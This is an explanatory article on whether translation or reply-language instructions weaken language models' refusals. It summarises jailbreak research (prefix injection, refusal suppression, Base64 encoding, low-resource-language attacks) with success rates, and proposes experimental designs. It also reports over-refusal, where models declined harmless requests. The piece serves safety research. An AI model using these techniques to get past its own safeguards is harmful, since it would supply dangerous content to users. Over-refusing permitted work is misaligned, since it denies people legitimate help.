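# Do instructions to translate, or to reply in a given language, weaken a language model's refusals?

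## How models learn to refuse, and where language enters a request

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as how to build a bomb. These refusals tend to be less reliable in languages with much less written material than English, so a question that a model declines in English may well get an answer in Zulu. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of refusal inside a model for English and the major Indic languages, calls this difference between languages a cross-lingual safety gap.

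A request can involve another language in several ways. A user can write the whole question in Swahili, write it in English and tell the model to answer in Swahili, or paste in a text and tell the model to translate it. The last two add an ordinary instruction, which may explain some of the weakening of refusals that people attribute to the language.

### How training produces a refusal

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training process compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make later predictions slightly better. The result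 is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may continue with more questions instead of an answer, because some texts, such as exam papers, list questions one after another.

The model also learns its languages at this stage, from far more text in some than in others. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. A language with more than 1% of the archive is high-resource, one with between 0.1% and 1% is medium-resource, and one with less than 0.1% is low-resource. Italian and Vietnamese are high-resource, Arabic and Thai are medium-resource, and Bengali and Swahili are low-resource. Bengali is in the lowest group despite having some 285 million native speakers, because the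 measure is based on the amount of text rather than the number of speakers.

Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples of requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer rewards replies that match what people prefer and penalises replies that don't. (Bengio and colleagues group both techniques under "post-training".) The model learns to follow requests, including requests about form, such as to keep a reply to three sentences, avoid jargon or write in Portuguese. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that training also penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, and they rely on this fact to explain why refusals fail.

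Safety training applies much the same techniques to different examples. The developer decides what the model should not produce and rewards it for declining. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical list: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The Gemma developers also tried to keep unjustified refusals low. Refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

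In practice, these stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between training and testing until the results satisfy them. Outsiders mostly can't see how a model was trained. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared the official instruction-tuned versions of several open models and found large differences in how often they complied with harmful requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with roughly 70% of the requests in one benchmark. The paper could not explain the differences because the developers do not publish their safety data. Similarly, a researcher who finds that a model refuses less in Thai usually has no way to look up how many Thai refusals were in its training data.

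### What counts as a refusal, and as a jailbreak

A refusal here means a reply in which the model declines a request for reasons of content or ethics. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) apply this definition in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, which tests models that translate and summarise Swiss court rulings. They count a reply that completes the task but warns about the disturbing subject as a disclaimer, not a refusal. The definition also excludes replies in which the model declines because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats the two kinds of declining as different behaviours, which models usually learn at different training stages and from different data.

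The sample refusals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, vary in length. Some are a one-sentence apology. Others give a reason and then offer something safer. For example, a user who asks for the steps to build a bomb gets a general description of how engineers plan a remotely activated device in industry or consumer electronics. The longer replies still count as refusals of the original request, even though they contain plenty of on-topic text.

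A jailbreak is an attempt to get around a refusal. In Wei and colleagues' definition, an original prompt, P, asks for something that safety training taught the model to avoid, and the attacker submits a modified prompt, P′, to try to get an on-topic response to P. They classify each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic response, or unclear. Their example of an unclear outcome is a model that describes how to make a bath bomb when asked about a bomb. They do not score responses for quality or accuracy, so a poor or inaccurate answer can still count as on-topic.

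This definition allows any modification. Translating P into Swahili produces a P′, and so does leaving P in English and adding a sentence about the language of the answer. The term "jailbreak" covers both if they work, even though they might work for different reasons. Often there is no attacker, although the word suggests one. Deng and colleagues point out that a person who simply asks in their own low-resource language can receive unsafe content without trying to bypass the model's safeguards.

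### Three languages in one message

Suppose a user pastes in a German paragraph about beekeeping and asks in English for a French summary. German is the source language, the language of the supplied text. English is the instruction language, and French is the output language, the language of the reply. If the user asks for Italian instead, the model reads the same German paragraph and an almost identical English instruction, but has to reply in Italian. If the user rewrites the original instruction in German, the paragraph doesn't change and the summary should still be in French.

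Wuhrmann and colleagues vary these three positions in their tests on court rulings. They always write the instruction in the language of the passage or of the reply, which would rule out the beekeeping request. Their reason is that nobody realistically gives instructions in a third, unrelated language.

An ordinary question comes without a separate text to work on, so any harmful content is in the user's own sentence and in the same language. If the user doesn't specify a language for the reply, the model generally uses the language of the question. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) checked this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in English and 11 other languages. Both models answered in the language of the prompt for at least 94.6% of the safety items in every language. A researcher who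 translates a question therefore usually changes the output language too, without asking for it.

That could matter because recognizing harm and producing a refusal seem to be separate steps inside a model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* traced both through Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model. A model's internal state at any point in its processing is a long list of numbers, and researchers can look for the direction in which that list shifts when the model recognizes harm and the direction in which it shifts when the model refuses. In this study the two directions were close to perpendicular at every layer, so moving along one barely changes the position along the other. An unfamiliar language might then disrupt how the model reads the request, how it writes the refusal, or both, but the geometry doesn't show which.

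### Four requests that people lump together

With the three positions in hand, it is easier to see that "using another language" covers at least four kinds of request.

| Request | Where the harmful content sits | What the user adds | Language of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question in another language | In the question, for instance in Swahili | Nothing | Usually that of the question |
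| Harmful question with a reply-language instruction | In the question, which can stay in English | A request that the answer be in a named language | The named language |
| Translation instruction | In text that the user supplies | A request to render that text into another language | The named language |
| Mixed-language request | In one part of a sentence, or spread across it | Not necessarily anything | Often left open |

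Asking a harmful question in another language adds no instruction to the request. If the model refuses the English version but answers the Swahili one, the cause is the language, or perhaps a translation that made the meaning less clear.

An instruction to reply in another language can leave the harmful question in English, where the model's safety training is probably densest, and change only the language of the reply. But it also adds a task to the request, even when the reply language is one with abundant text, such as French.

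A translation instruction turns harmful content into material for the model to work on. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones. A harmful task has an intent that breaks the rules, whatever text comes with it. A harmless task, such as translating, summarising or polishing, looks acceptable on its own, but the text the user supplies may be harmful. They say safety training has mostly taught models to refuse harmful tasks, with less focus on harmful content inside harmless ones.

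A faithful translation also returns only what the user supplied, in another language, whereas an answer to a harmful question tells them something new. If the supplied text is itself a harmful question, the correct translation restates the question without answering it.

A completed translation of a harmful text can count as a safety failure or as correct behaviour, depending on whose standard is used. Chu and colleagues think a model should refuse, and they compare it with professional translators, whose international association has a code of ethics that requires them to turn down material that could harm the public interest. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec treats disallowed content the same in any language, so answering a bomb question in Swahili is as much a violation as answering it in English. But it allows the model to translate restricted text that the user has supplied,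 provided the model adds nothing and refines nothing, because a user who already has the text gains little from the translation. Sexual content involving minors stays forbidden in every form. OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026. The changes described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not include the translation rule, though the notes also mention a few small edits without specifying them.

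A mixed-language request uses more than one language in a single prompt. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, divide each harmful request into what the user asks the model to produce and its harmful subject. In a harmless example, "write a short guide" would be the first part and "pruning apple trees" the second. They translate either part into Chinese or Spanish and keep the connecting words in English. Translating the whole prompt, as is usual, can't show which part caused any change in refusals. They acknowledge that the two parts differ in length, so switching which one is in Chinese also changes how much Chinese the prompt contains. According to their review of related work, Yoo and colleagues mix up to ten languages within a prompt, while Ifebi and colleagues translate only the words that differ between a harmful prompt and a harmless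 counterpart.

### Two explanations for the same failure

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and both apply to requests that involve another language.

Developers train a model to follow instructions and also to decline harmful requests, but some prompts make it impossible to do both. A refusal fails because of competing objectives when the model's training to follow instructions, or to continue text plausibly, outweighs its training to refuse.

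Mismatched generalization causes a failure when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a question in Swahili well enough to answer it without ever having been trained to refuse one in that language.

There is good evidence that a model's safety depends on which languages its refusal training covers. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built a set of refusal examples in 12 European languages and used it to train models under controlled conditions. Refusal training in English alone did not make the models safe in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Training in several languages could improve safety without lowering the models' scores on a test of general knowledge.

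Wei and colleagues class translation into other languages as mismatched generalization, along with Morse code and simple ciphers. That seems right for a question in Swahili with nothing added. A harmful question with a request to answer in Swahili is harder to classify, because the reply has to be in a language that safety training may have missed, and the message also contains a harmless instruction of the kind the model has learned to follow. Under either explanation, such a request should sometimes succeed, but the right fix depends on how much of the success is due to the instruction and how much to the language. More refusal examples in more languages would help to close a gap in coverage, but they might do little for a model that stops refusing whenever a user attaches a harmless instruction.

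## The argument that a language instruction competes with refusal

Wei and colleagues developed the idea of competing objectives from two English-only jailbreaks. Both state the harmful question plainly and add an instruction about how to word the reply. In prefix injection, the user tells the model to begin with a cheerful sentence that promises an answer. In refusal suppression, the user forbids the usual wording of a refusal, such as apologies and disclaimers.

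They think prefix injection works in two steps. First, the model writes the cheerful opening the prompt asks for, because the request is harmless and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. An answer is then the most likely continuation, because in the model's pretraining text, people who have just agreed to help seldom refuse a line later. Refusal suppression instead uses rules that make the first words of a typical refusal less likely. The model starts with something else, and is then more likely to continue than to switch to a refusal.

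### Where the trade-off comes from

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an early version of GPT-4 had become so cautious that it refused innocuous requests. To correct this, OpenAI used a second model to grade replies against a written rubric. The grader could reward refusals on prompts that asked for harmful content and non-refusals on prompts known to be safe. A harmful question with a harmless instruction attached resembles both kinds of prompt.

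Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective of InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the quantity that training tries to maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

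In the first bracket, x is a prompt, y is a reply, and r is a score from a reward model, which OpenAI trained on people's rankings of replies. The two π terms are the probabilities of that reply under the model in training (RL) and under the copy that supervised fine-tuning produced (SFT). The logarithm grows as the model in training drifts away from that copy, and β sets how much the drift costs. In the last term, x is ordinary pretraining text, and γ sets the reward for still predicting it well. OpenAI added this term because the model's scores on standard language tests had dropped. (Wei and colleagues describe the drift penalty as distance from the base model, but the formula measures it from the fine-tuned copy.)

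Safety enters this formula only through r, which also has to reward helpfulness. The InstructGPT developers acknowledged that the two can conflict when a user asks for something harmful, and they put helpfulness first during training.

A standard result shows how large the trade-off can be. If γ is zero and training works perfectly, the odds of a refusal come out as

$$\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(\text{refuse})}{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(\text{comply})}=\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{refuse})}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{comply})}\times e^{(r_{\text{refuse}}-r_{\text{comply}})/\beta}$$

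Suppose the fine-tuned copy is 1,000 times more likely to comply with a prompt than to refuse it. A refusal then needs a reward about 6.9β higher than compliance to reach even odds, whereas it needs no higher reward if the copy is equally likely to do either. An added instruction that makes a refusal unlikely therefore raises the reward that the refusal needs. Wei and colleagues conclude that a larger model won't fix the problem, because the conflict is in the training objective, and that developers may have to build in human values from pretraining onwards.

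The formula doesn't predict how a model will handle a prompt unlike those in its training, though. A developer can also train against a particular jailbreak. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and three of the four popular role-play jailbreaks they tried on it never worked. With two of those three, the model also refused a harmless question about a mythical creature. We would expect this kind of over-refusal if the objectives compete. But if extra training examples can stop a jailbreak at all, some of the failure was due to gaps in the training examples, which is the rival explanation.

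### The checks on GPT-4

Any extra instruction might disturb a refusal, whatever its content. To check this, Wei and colleagues paired each jailbreak with a control instruction and ran both on 32 harmful prompts, half from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's adversarial tests. They labelled the replies by hand. The control for prefix injection told the model to open with a neutral greeting. The control for refusal suppression inverted the rules to suggest apologies and disclaimers. The table gives the share of prompts that drew a harmful, on-topic reply.

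| Added instruction | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Begin with a compliant opening | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Begin with a neutral greeting | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Avoid the usual phrases of a refusal | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| The same rules, inverted | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On GPT-4, the compliant opening succeeded on seven prompts and the greeting on two. That margin is small, and the compliant opening never worked on Claude v1.3. The evidence for refusal suppression is better. It succeeded on eight prompts on GPT-4 and five on Claude, while its control succeeded on none on either model. So the content of the instruction mattered, at least for these two models from spring 2023. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data, and they call their confirmation of the theory indirect.

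### Why the first words matter so much

Later work on open models supports the claim that a reply tends to continue as it began. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, on 330 harmful instructions. The model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they forced the base version, which has had no safety training, to start its replies with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they instead started the safety-trained models' replies with the opening of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to more than 50% as they supplied more of the answer.

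The reason may be that training seldom includes replies that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, which, as Qi and colleagues point out, people don't naturally write. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how training adjusts the weights. They measured how strongly two base models predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word) in 256 refusals and 256 harmful replies. In both kinds of reply, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. Once a refusal has begun with "I cannot", the base model can already predict most of the rest, so training has little to correct in the later tokens and mostly adjusts how the model predicts the opening.

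Developers can weaken this tendency. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm persist while it writes a harmful reply. The model became more likely to stop and refuse when the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn was inserted partway through the reply. A model can therefore still refuse after it has begun to answer, though ordinary training gives it little practice at doing so.

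### Applying the account to a reply-language instruction

Suppose a user asks a harmful question in English and requests the answer in French. Writing in French is harmless, so the model tends to follow that part of the message. The reply then has to start in French, which makes the familiar English "I cannot" unlikely. It could start with an answer or with a French refusal, such as "Je ne peux pas", and the model will probably continue with whichever it starts.

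The argument depends on whether an instruction to reply in French raises the probability of a helpful French opening more than that of a French refusal. Prefix injection dictates an opening that promises help, and refusal suppression makes one more likely by ruling out apologies. A reply-language instruction does neither, so it can weaken refusals only if something else favours an answer.

The model may go along with the rest of a message because it is following a harmless instruction in it. If so, French is irrelevant, and a request for bullet points should weaken refusals as much. The controls on GPT-4 suggest the effect would be small. GPT-4 gave two harmful replies when asked for a neutral greeting, one with no added instruction, and none with the inverted rules. But in another test, Wei and colleagues asked for a couplet about ducks, then asked the harmful question, then withdrew the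 request for the couplet. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 6 of the 32 prompts and Claude v1.3 to none. An irrelevant task can therefore sometimes weaken a refusal, so a study of reply-language instructions needs a neutral control instruction to measure this effect.

A language instruction may also weaken refusals because the model's stock refusals are in English and would break the instruction. In the closest test to this, Wei and colleagues told models to use no punctuation, no word longer than seven letters, and no "the". These style rules don't mention refusing, but the models' polished refusals would violate them. Under the rules, GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 7 of the 32 prompts, Claude v1.3 to 8, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo to 22. Wei and colleagues attribute the result to this conflict, but they did not run a matching control for the style rules, so the effect could also come from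 having several odd constraints at once.

A strong objection to applying this to languages is that a refusal in French obeys an instruction to write in French. The model can therefore satisfy both objectives at once, which it can't do under a rule that bans refusing. Models do apologize and state their limits in whichever language the instructions call for. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) gave a model contradictory orders about the language of a harmless blog post, one from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and one from the user. In one run, after the researchers had adjusted its internal state, the model opened in French with "Je suis désolé". In another, it wrote in English that it could only respond in French. Neither request was harmful, so the study doesn't show how often a model would refuse this way, but the model can clearly produce the wording.

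The objection is strongest for languages like French, in which a model has probably seen plenty of refusals, and weaker for Zulu or Hmong. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training prompts were in English, and according to the GPT-4 report, OpenAI designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English. If a model has hardly ever produced a refusal in Zulu, an instruction to answer in Zulu rules out its usual way of starting a refusal and doesn't provide another. But a lack of Zulu refusals is also an example of mismatched generalization, so the two explanations are hardest to tell apart in the languages where the instruction should conflict most with refusal.

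An instruction to answer in English is a useful test of this argument because a stock English refusal satisfies it. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), researchers sent a model Punjabi prompts that used persuasion to ask for help with illegal activities. Telling the model to respond in English raised the average attack success rate from 68.89% to 82.22%. A conflict between the instruction and English refusals can't explain that increase. Adding any extra instruction might have had the same effect, or the model might have given fuller answers in English, which a judge would more readily count as harmful.

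### Why a translation instruction creates a stronger conflict

The objection that a model can follow a language instruction by refusing in that language mostly doesn't apply to translation instructions. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks for a French translation, a refusal leaves the task undone, even if the refusal is in French.

In a translation task, the harmful words are in the text to be translated, not in the request itself. Models often need to distinguish the two, since the text may contain commands that the user doesn't want the model to carry out. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes several system prompts that tell the model to translate or summarise supplied text as content and ignore any instructions inside it. Some also tell the model to decline any part of the task that would itself enable harm. A model that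 has learned to separate the text from the request, but not to decline the harmful parts, could translate a dangerous text without treating the request as dangerous.

Chu and colleagues trace such failures to safety training's focus on harmful tasks. They add that this training mainly suppresses harmful material from a model's own knowledge, whereas here the user supplies the material. The failure could be a case of competing objectives, in which the instruction to translate outweighs the reason to refuse. It could equally be mismatched generalization, in which safety training missed a *kind of task* rather than a language. A high success rate for translation doesn't favour either explanation. It would help to know whether the model polishes the same text in its original language just as often. If it does, the task matters rather than the change of language.

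### What each explanation predicts

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, followed Wei and colleagues in classifying translation as a case of mismatched generalization, which they used to explain GPT-4's failures on harmful questions in languages such as Zulu. They acknowledge that their experiment shows how the jailbreak works but not why. In both papers, the attacker translates the question before sending it, so neither classification covers an instruction to reply in a given language.

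Wei and colleagues' categories also overlap. They give requests for an unusual output format, such as the data format JSON, as an example of mismatched generalization, but they present their JSON experiment as a form of style injection, which they introduced as a case of competing objectives. An instruction about the language of a reply is also an instruction about its form, so it could fit either category.

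The mismatched generalization explanation has become more specific since 2023. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, distinguishes recognising harm from refusing, and uses this distinction to explain why different attacks succeed. When the question is in English, the model should recognise the harm as well as it ever does, so a gap in the coverage of safety training would have to affect the refusal. That gap may be closing in some newer models. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, and found that language had a limited effect on jailbreaks across seven languages. If better coverage is the reason, mismatched generalization predicts that reply-language instructions will lose their effect too, whereas a conflict between objectives could persist despite that coverage.

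In the predictions below, mismatched generalization has its usual meaning, a gap in the languages that safety training covered. If the term also includes gaps in the kinds of task covered, mismatched generalization can explain nearly every result in the competing-objectives column, and an experiment that tests only language can't rule it out.

| Test | If objectives compete | If safety training missed the language |
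|---|---|---|
| Harmful question in a low-resource language, no added instruction | No added task, so no extra conflict | Fewer refusals |
| English question, answer requested in French | Somewhat fewer refusals, unless the model readily refuses in French | Little or no change |
| English question, answer requested in a low-resource language | Fewer refusals, especially if the model has no ready refusal in that language | Fewer refusals, if the gap affects how the model writes them |
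| English question, answer explicitly requested in English | A small drop in refusals if any harmless instruction competes; none if the cause is a clash with English refusals | No change |
| English question with a neutral control instruction | The same as for an explicit request for English | No change |
| Harmful text to translate, compared with the same text to polish in its original language | Fewer refusals than for a direct harmful question in both tasks | Fewer refusals mainly when translation involves a poorly covered language |
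| More refusal training in more languages | The effect of the instruction largely remains | The difference between languages shrinks |

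## How an experiment can separate the instruction from the language

Asking a model to answer a harmful question in Swahili adds an instruction and also changes the language of the reply. An experiment can separate the two effects by sending the same question in several versions, so that some pairs differ only in the instruction and others differ only in language.

### The smallest useful design

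The researcher writes each harmful question in English and in Swahili, then sends both versions in four forms: with nothing added, with a control instruction about layout, with a request to answer in English, and with a request to answer in Swahili. The table shows which language the reply should be in.

| Added instruction | Reply to the English question | Reply to the Swahili question |
|---|---|---|
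| None | English | Usually Swahili |
| Use numbered paragraphs | English | Usually Swahili |
| Answer in English | English | English |
| Answer in Swahili | Swahili | Swahili |

An English question normally gets an English answer, so a request to answer it in English adds an instruction and changes nothing else. If refusals fall, the reply language can't be the cause. Requesting the answer in Swahili instead changes the reply language but keeps the number of instructions the same.

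The layout instruction serves as a control because any added text can affect refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments, with and without a prefix that presented the task as the court's work. The prefix raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, from 12.5% to 23.4% in French, and from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. It didn't ask for a change of language, yet its effect depended heavily on the language of the test. Without a control, a researcher who saw that pattern with a reply-language instruction could easily attribute it to the instruction's content.

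For translation instructions, the baseline has to be another task on the same text, such as polishing it, because a text with no instruction gives the model nothing to do.

The researcher also has to choose a language for the instruction. Wuhrmann and colleagues vary this language in their tests on court rulings. An English instruction attached to a Swahili question mixes two languages in one message, but the model may follow a Swahili instruction less reliably. Testing both would show whether the choice matters.

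### A formula for the separate effects

A standard statistical model, logistic regression, can summarise the four main conditions, which combine an English or Swahili question with either no instruction or a request for a Swahili answer:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\cdot\text{language}+c\cdot\text{instruction}+d\cdot(\text{language}\times\text{instruction})$$

Here p is the probability that the model complies, and p/(1−p) is the odds, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. "Language" is 0 for the English question and 1 for the Swahili one. "Instruction" is 1 if the prompt requests a Swahili answer and 0 if it doesn't. The English question without the request has log-odds a. Asking in Swahili adds b, and including the request adds c. The interaction, d, is the further change in log-odds when the prompt does both.

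Effects that add on the log scale multiply on the odds scale. If Swahili alone doubles the odds of compliance and the instruction alone triples them, both together multiply the odds by six when d is zero and by more when d is positive. The layout instruction and the request for English each have their own c, and subtracting the layout instruction's c from the other values of c leaves the part that depends on naming a language.

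| Term | If objectives compete | If safety training missed the language |
|---|---|---|
| b | About zero | Positive for a low-resource language |
| c | Positive, unless the model readily refuses in the requested language | About zero for French; positive for Swahili if the model has trouble writing refusals in it |
| d | About zero, or positive if the instruction also stops the model from falling back on an English refusal | About zero if the trouble is in reading the question; about −c if it is in writing the refusal |

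To see why the last entry holds, suppose a model reads Swahili well but has hardly ever written a refusal in it. An English question with a request for a Swahili answer succeeds about as often as a Swahili question, because both lead to a Swahili reply. Adding the request to the Swahili question has no effect, since the model would reply in Swahili anyway. So b and c are about equal, and d has to cancel one of them.

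A positive c for French, after subtracting the effect of the layout instruction, would therefore be much better evidence for competing objectives than a positive c for Swahili. Both explanations can also be true of the same model, and each coefficient would then combine their effects.

### The Base64 experiment

Wei and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023, using Base64 encoding instead of a language. Base64 is a standard way to write data as letters, digits and a few symbols. People can't easily read it, but GPT-4 had learned to. The researchers sent their 32 harmful prompts in plain or encoded form, and in some conditions asked for an encoded answer. The table shows the share of prompts that drew a harmful, on-topic reply, with the number of prompts in brackets.

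| Condition | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.03 (1) | 0.00 (0) |
| Encoded question, with a sentence saying that it is encoded | 0.09 (3) | 0.00 (0) |
| Plain question, encoded answer requested | 0.06 (2) | 0.03 (1) |
| Encoded question, encoded answer requested | 0.34 (11) | 0.38 (12) |
| Encoded question, no added text | 0.16 (5) | 0.03 (1) |

The first four rows form a two-by-two. On GPT-4, each change alone does little, and together they succeed on a third of the prompts. If the two effects simply multiplied, the odds with both would be

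$$\frac{(3/29)\times(2/30)}{1/31}\approx 0.21$$

which is a probability of about 0.18, or between five and six prompts. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 11. (Adding percentage points instead of multiplying odds would predict only four, so the size of an interaction depends on the scale.)

That looks like a positive d, but the calculation rests on very few prompts. Only one plain question succeeded. If two had, the prediction would drop from 0.18 to 0.09, and if none had, it could not be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for d runs from about −1.9 to 3.7, so the true interaction could be anything from dividing the odds by 7 to multiplying them by 41. With effects of the size seen here, a study would need roughly 650 prompts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction.

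The conditions also differ in more than the encoding. According to the appendix, the model received the plain question exactly as written, but the encoded question in the second row came with an added instruction to respond to an encoded request. The fifth row has no added text, so it is the better match for the plain question. With that row in the calculation, the predicted rate is 0.28, or about nine prompts against the 11 observed, and most of the apparent interaction disappears.

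GPT-4 gave three harmful replies with the introductory sentence and five without it, so the sentence may even have made harmful replies less likely. Wei and colleagues print one refusal in which GPT-4 decodes the request into ordinary English before declining it. Writing out the harmful question in plain words could make a refusal more likely, but a difference of two prompts is too small to establish that.

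Claude's results look more like an interaction. It gave at most one harmful reply in each of the other conditions, but 12 when both question and answer were encoded. Simple multiplication doesn't work here because some of the counts are zero. A common workaround is to add half a reply to every count. The first three rows then predict a rate of about 0.05 for this condition, far below the 0.38 found. But the margin of error is wide enough that there may be no interaction. Claude also failed a harmless test question when both question and answer were encoded, so at least some of its trouble in this condition was with the encoding itself. It could still give 12 harmful replies because a reply doesn't have to be accurate to be labeled harmful.

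Wei and colleagues think encoded output helps because a model's partly written answer affects whether it refuses, and encoding disguises that answer. The same could happen in a language in which the model has seldom refused, but Base64 isn't a language. It spells out an English sentence in other characters, so a model that decodes it gets English. People don't converse in it, and training data is unlikely to include refusals written in it, whereas even a low-resource language has ordinary text in which people say no. Encoding a question may also suggest that the user has something to hide. Wei and colleagues note claims that safety training generalises across languages, and take their result as a warning about inputs much further from the training data.

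### Recent studies that vary the reply language

Among experiments with harmful requests in real languages, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) comes closest to the full design. It tested ten models as agents that could fetch a web page. Each of the 296 harmful requests came with the address of a page that directly helped with the harmful goal. The model decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote an answer, which GPT-4o scored for harm.

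One experiment kept the request in English and translated the page into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. The model's system prompt contained an instruction to answer either only in English or only in the page's language. The two instructions had the same form, so any difference in their effects comes from the language they name.

Four of the models were closed-weight: two Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. On requests where these models fetched the page under both instructions, 50.3% of their answers were harmful when they were told to write in English and 57.4% when they were told to write in the page's language. The rise was 12.3 percentage points for Chinese and Hindi. For Igbo and Swahili it was 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

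If refusals weakened because safety training covered some languages poorly, the effect should be larger in Igbo and Swahili, which have much less text on the web than Chinese and Hindi. In an automated audit, requiring models to use a given language raised the share of answers that were refusals by 7.3 points in Igbo and 17.6 in Swahili, but lowered it by 7.8 points in Chinese and 9.9 in Hindi. Poor writing in Igbo and Swahili could hide weaker refusals, but it doesn't seem to fully explain the results. Competing objectives fits the Chinese and Hindi results better, but doesn't explain why the same kind of instruction increased refusals in the other two languages.

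The rise in harm may have another cause. The requested language was always either English or the language of the page, so a model that answered in the page's language could copy harmful passages without translating them. Asking for Hindi answers about a Chinese page would remove this advantage. The models also answered fewer requests when they had to use the page's language. Nawal and colleagues' counts add up to 1,602 scored answers with that instruction and 1,914 with the English one. The harmful share of all scored answers rose from 43.5% to 57.4%, but the number of harmful answers rose only from about 830 to 920.

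Their data also allow a rough check on whether an instruction matters when it doesn't change the reply language. With a translated page and no instruction about the reply, the closed-weight models answered in English at least about 95% of the time, and 42.7% of their answers were harmful. When they were instructed to answer in English, the rate was 43.5%. This small difference counts against the idea that any harmless instruction competes with refusal. However, the two figures come from separate runs, and an instruction in the system prompt may compete less than one in the user's message.

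In a separate experiment with English pages, translating the request into Chinese or Hindi raised the closed-weight models' harmful share by 20.7 points, compared with 12.3 points for the reply instruction. But a translated request usually changed the reply language too, which may account for some of the 20.7-point increase. Nawal and colleagues never combined a translated request with a reply instruction, so d can't be calculated from their results.

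Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, tested all four combinations of question and answer language in English and Norwegian, but they used harmless questions and measured the length of the answers. Answers to English questions averaged 428 words in English and 204 in Norwegian, while answers to Norwegian questions averaged 268 words in English and 345 in Norwegian. The interaction between question and answer language is 428 + 345 − 204 − 268, or about 300 words.

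But only the two cross-language conditions included an instruction about the reply, so the interaction is exactly the difference between the two conditions without an instruction and the two with one. An instruction that shortened every answer by 150 words would produce the whole interaction, even if the languages had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues point out this flaw, and add that the instruction was in English in one cross-language condition and in Norwegian in the other. Stating the reply language in all four conditions would fix the first problem.

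Their study also has a little evidence on refusals. Content filters blocked 26 of the 1,400 planned replies. All 26 were to Norwegian prompts, half of which asked for an answer in Norwegian and half in English, so blocking varied with the language of the prompt but not with the language requested for the reply. But the 26 came from only three questions, two of which were harmless requests to translate medical text.

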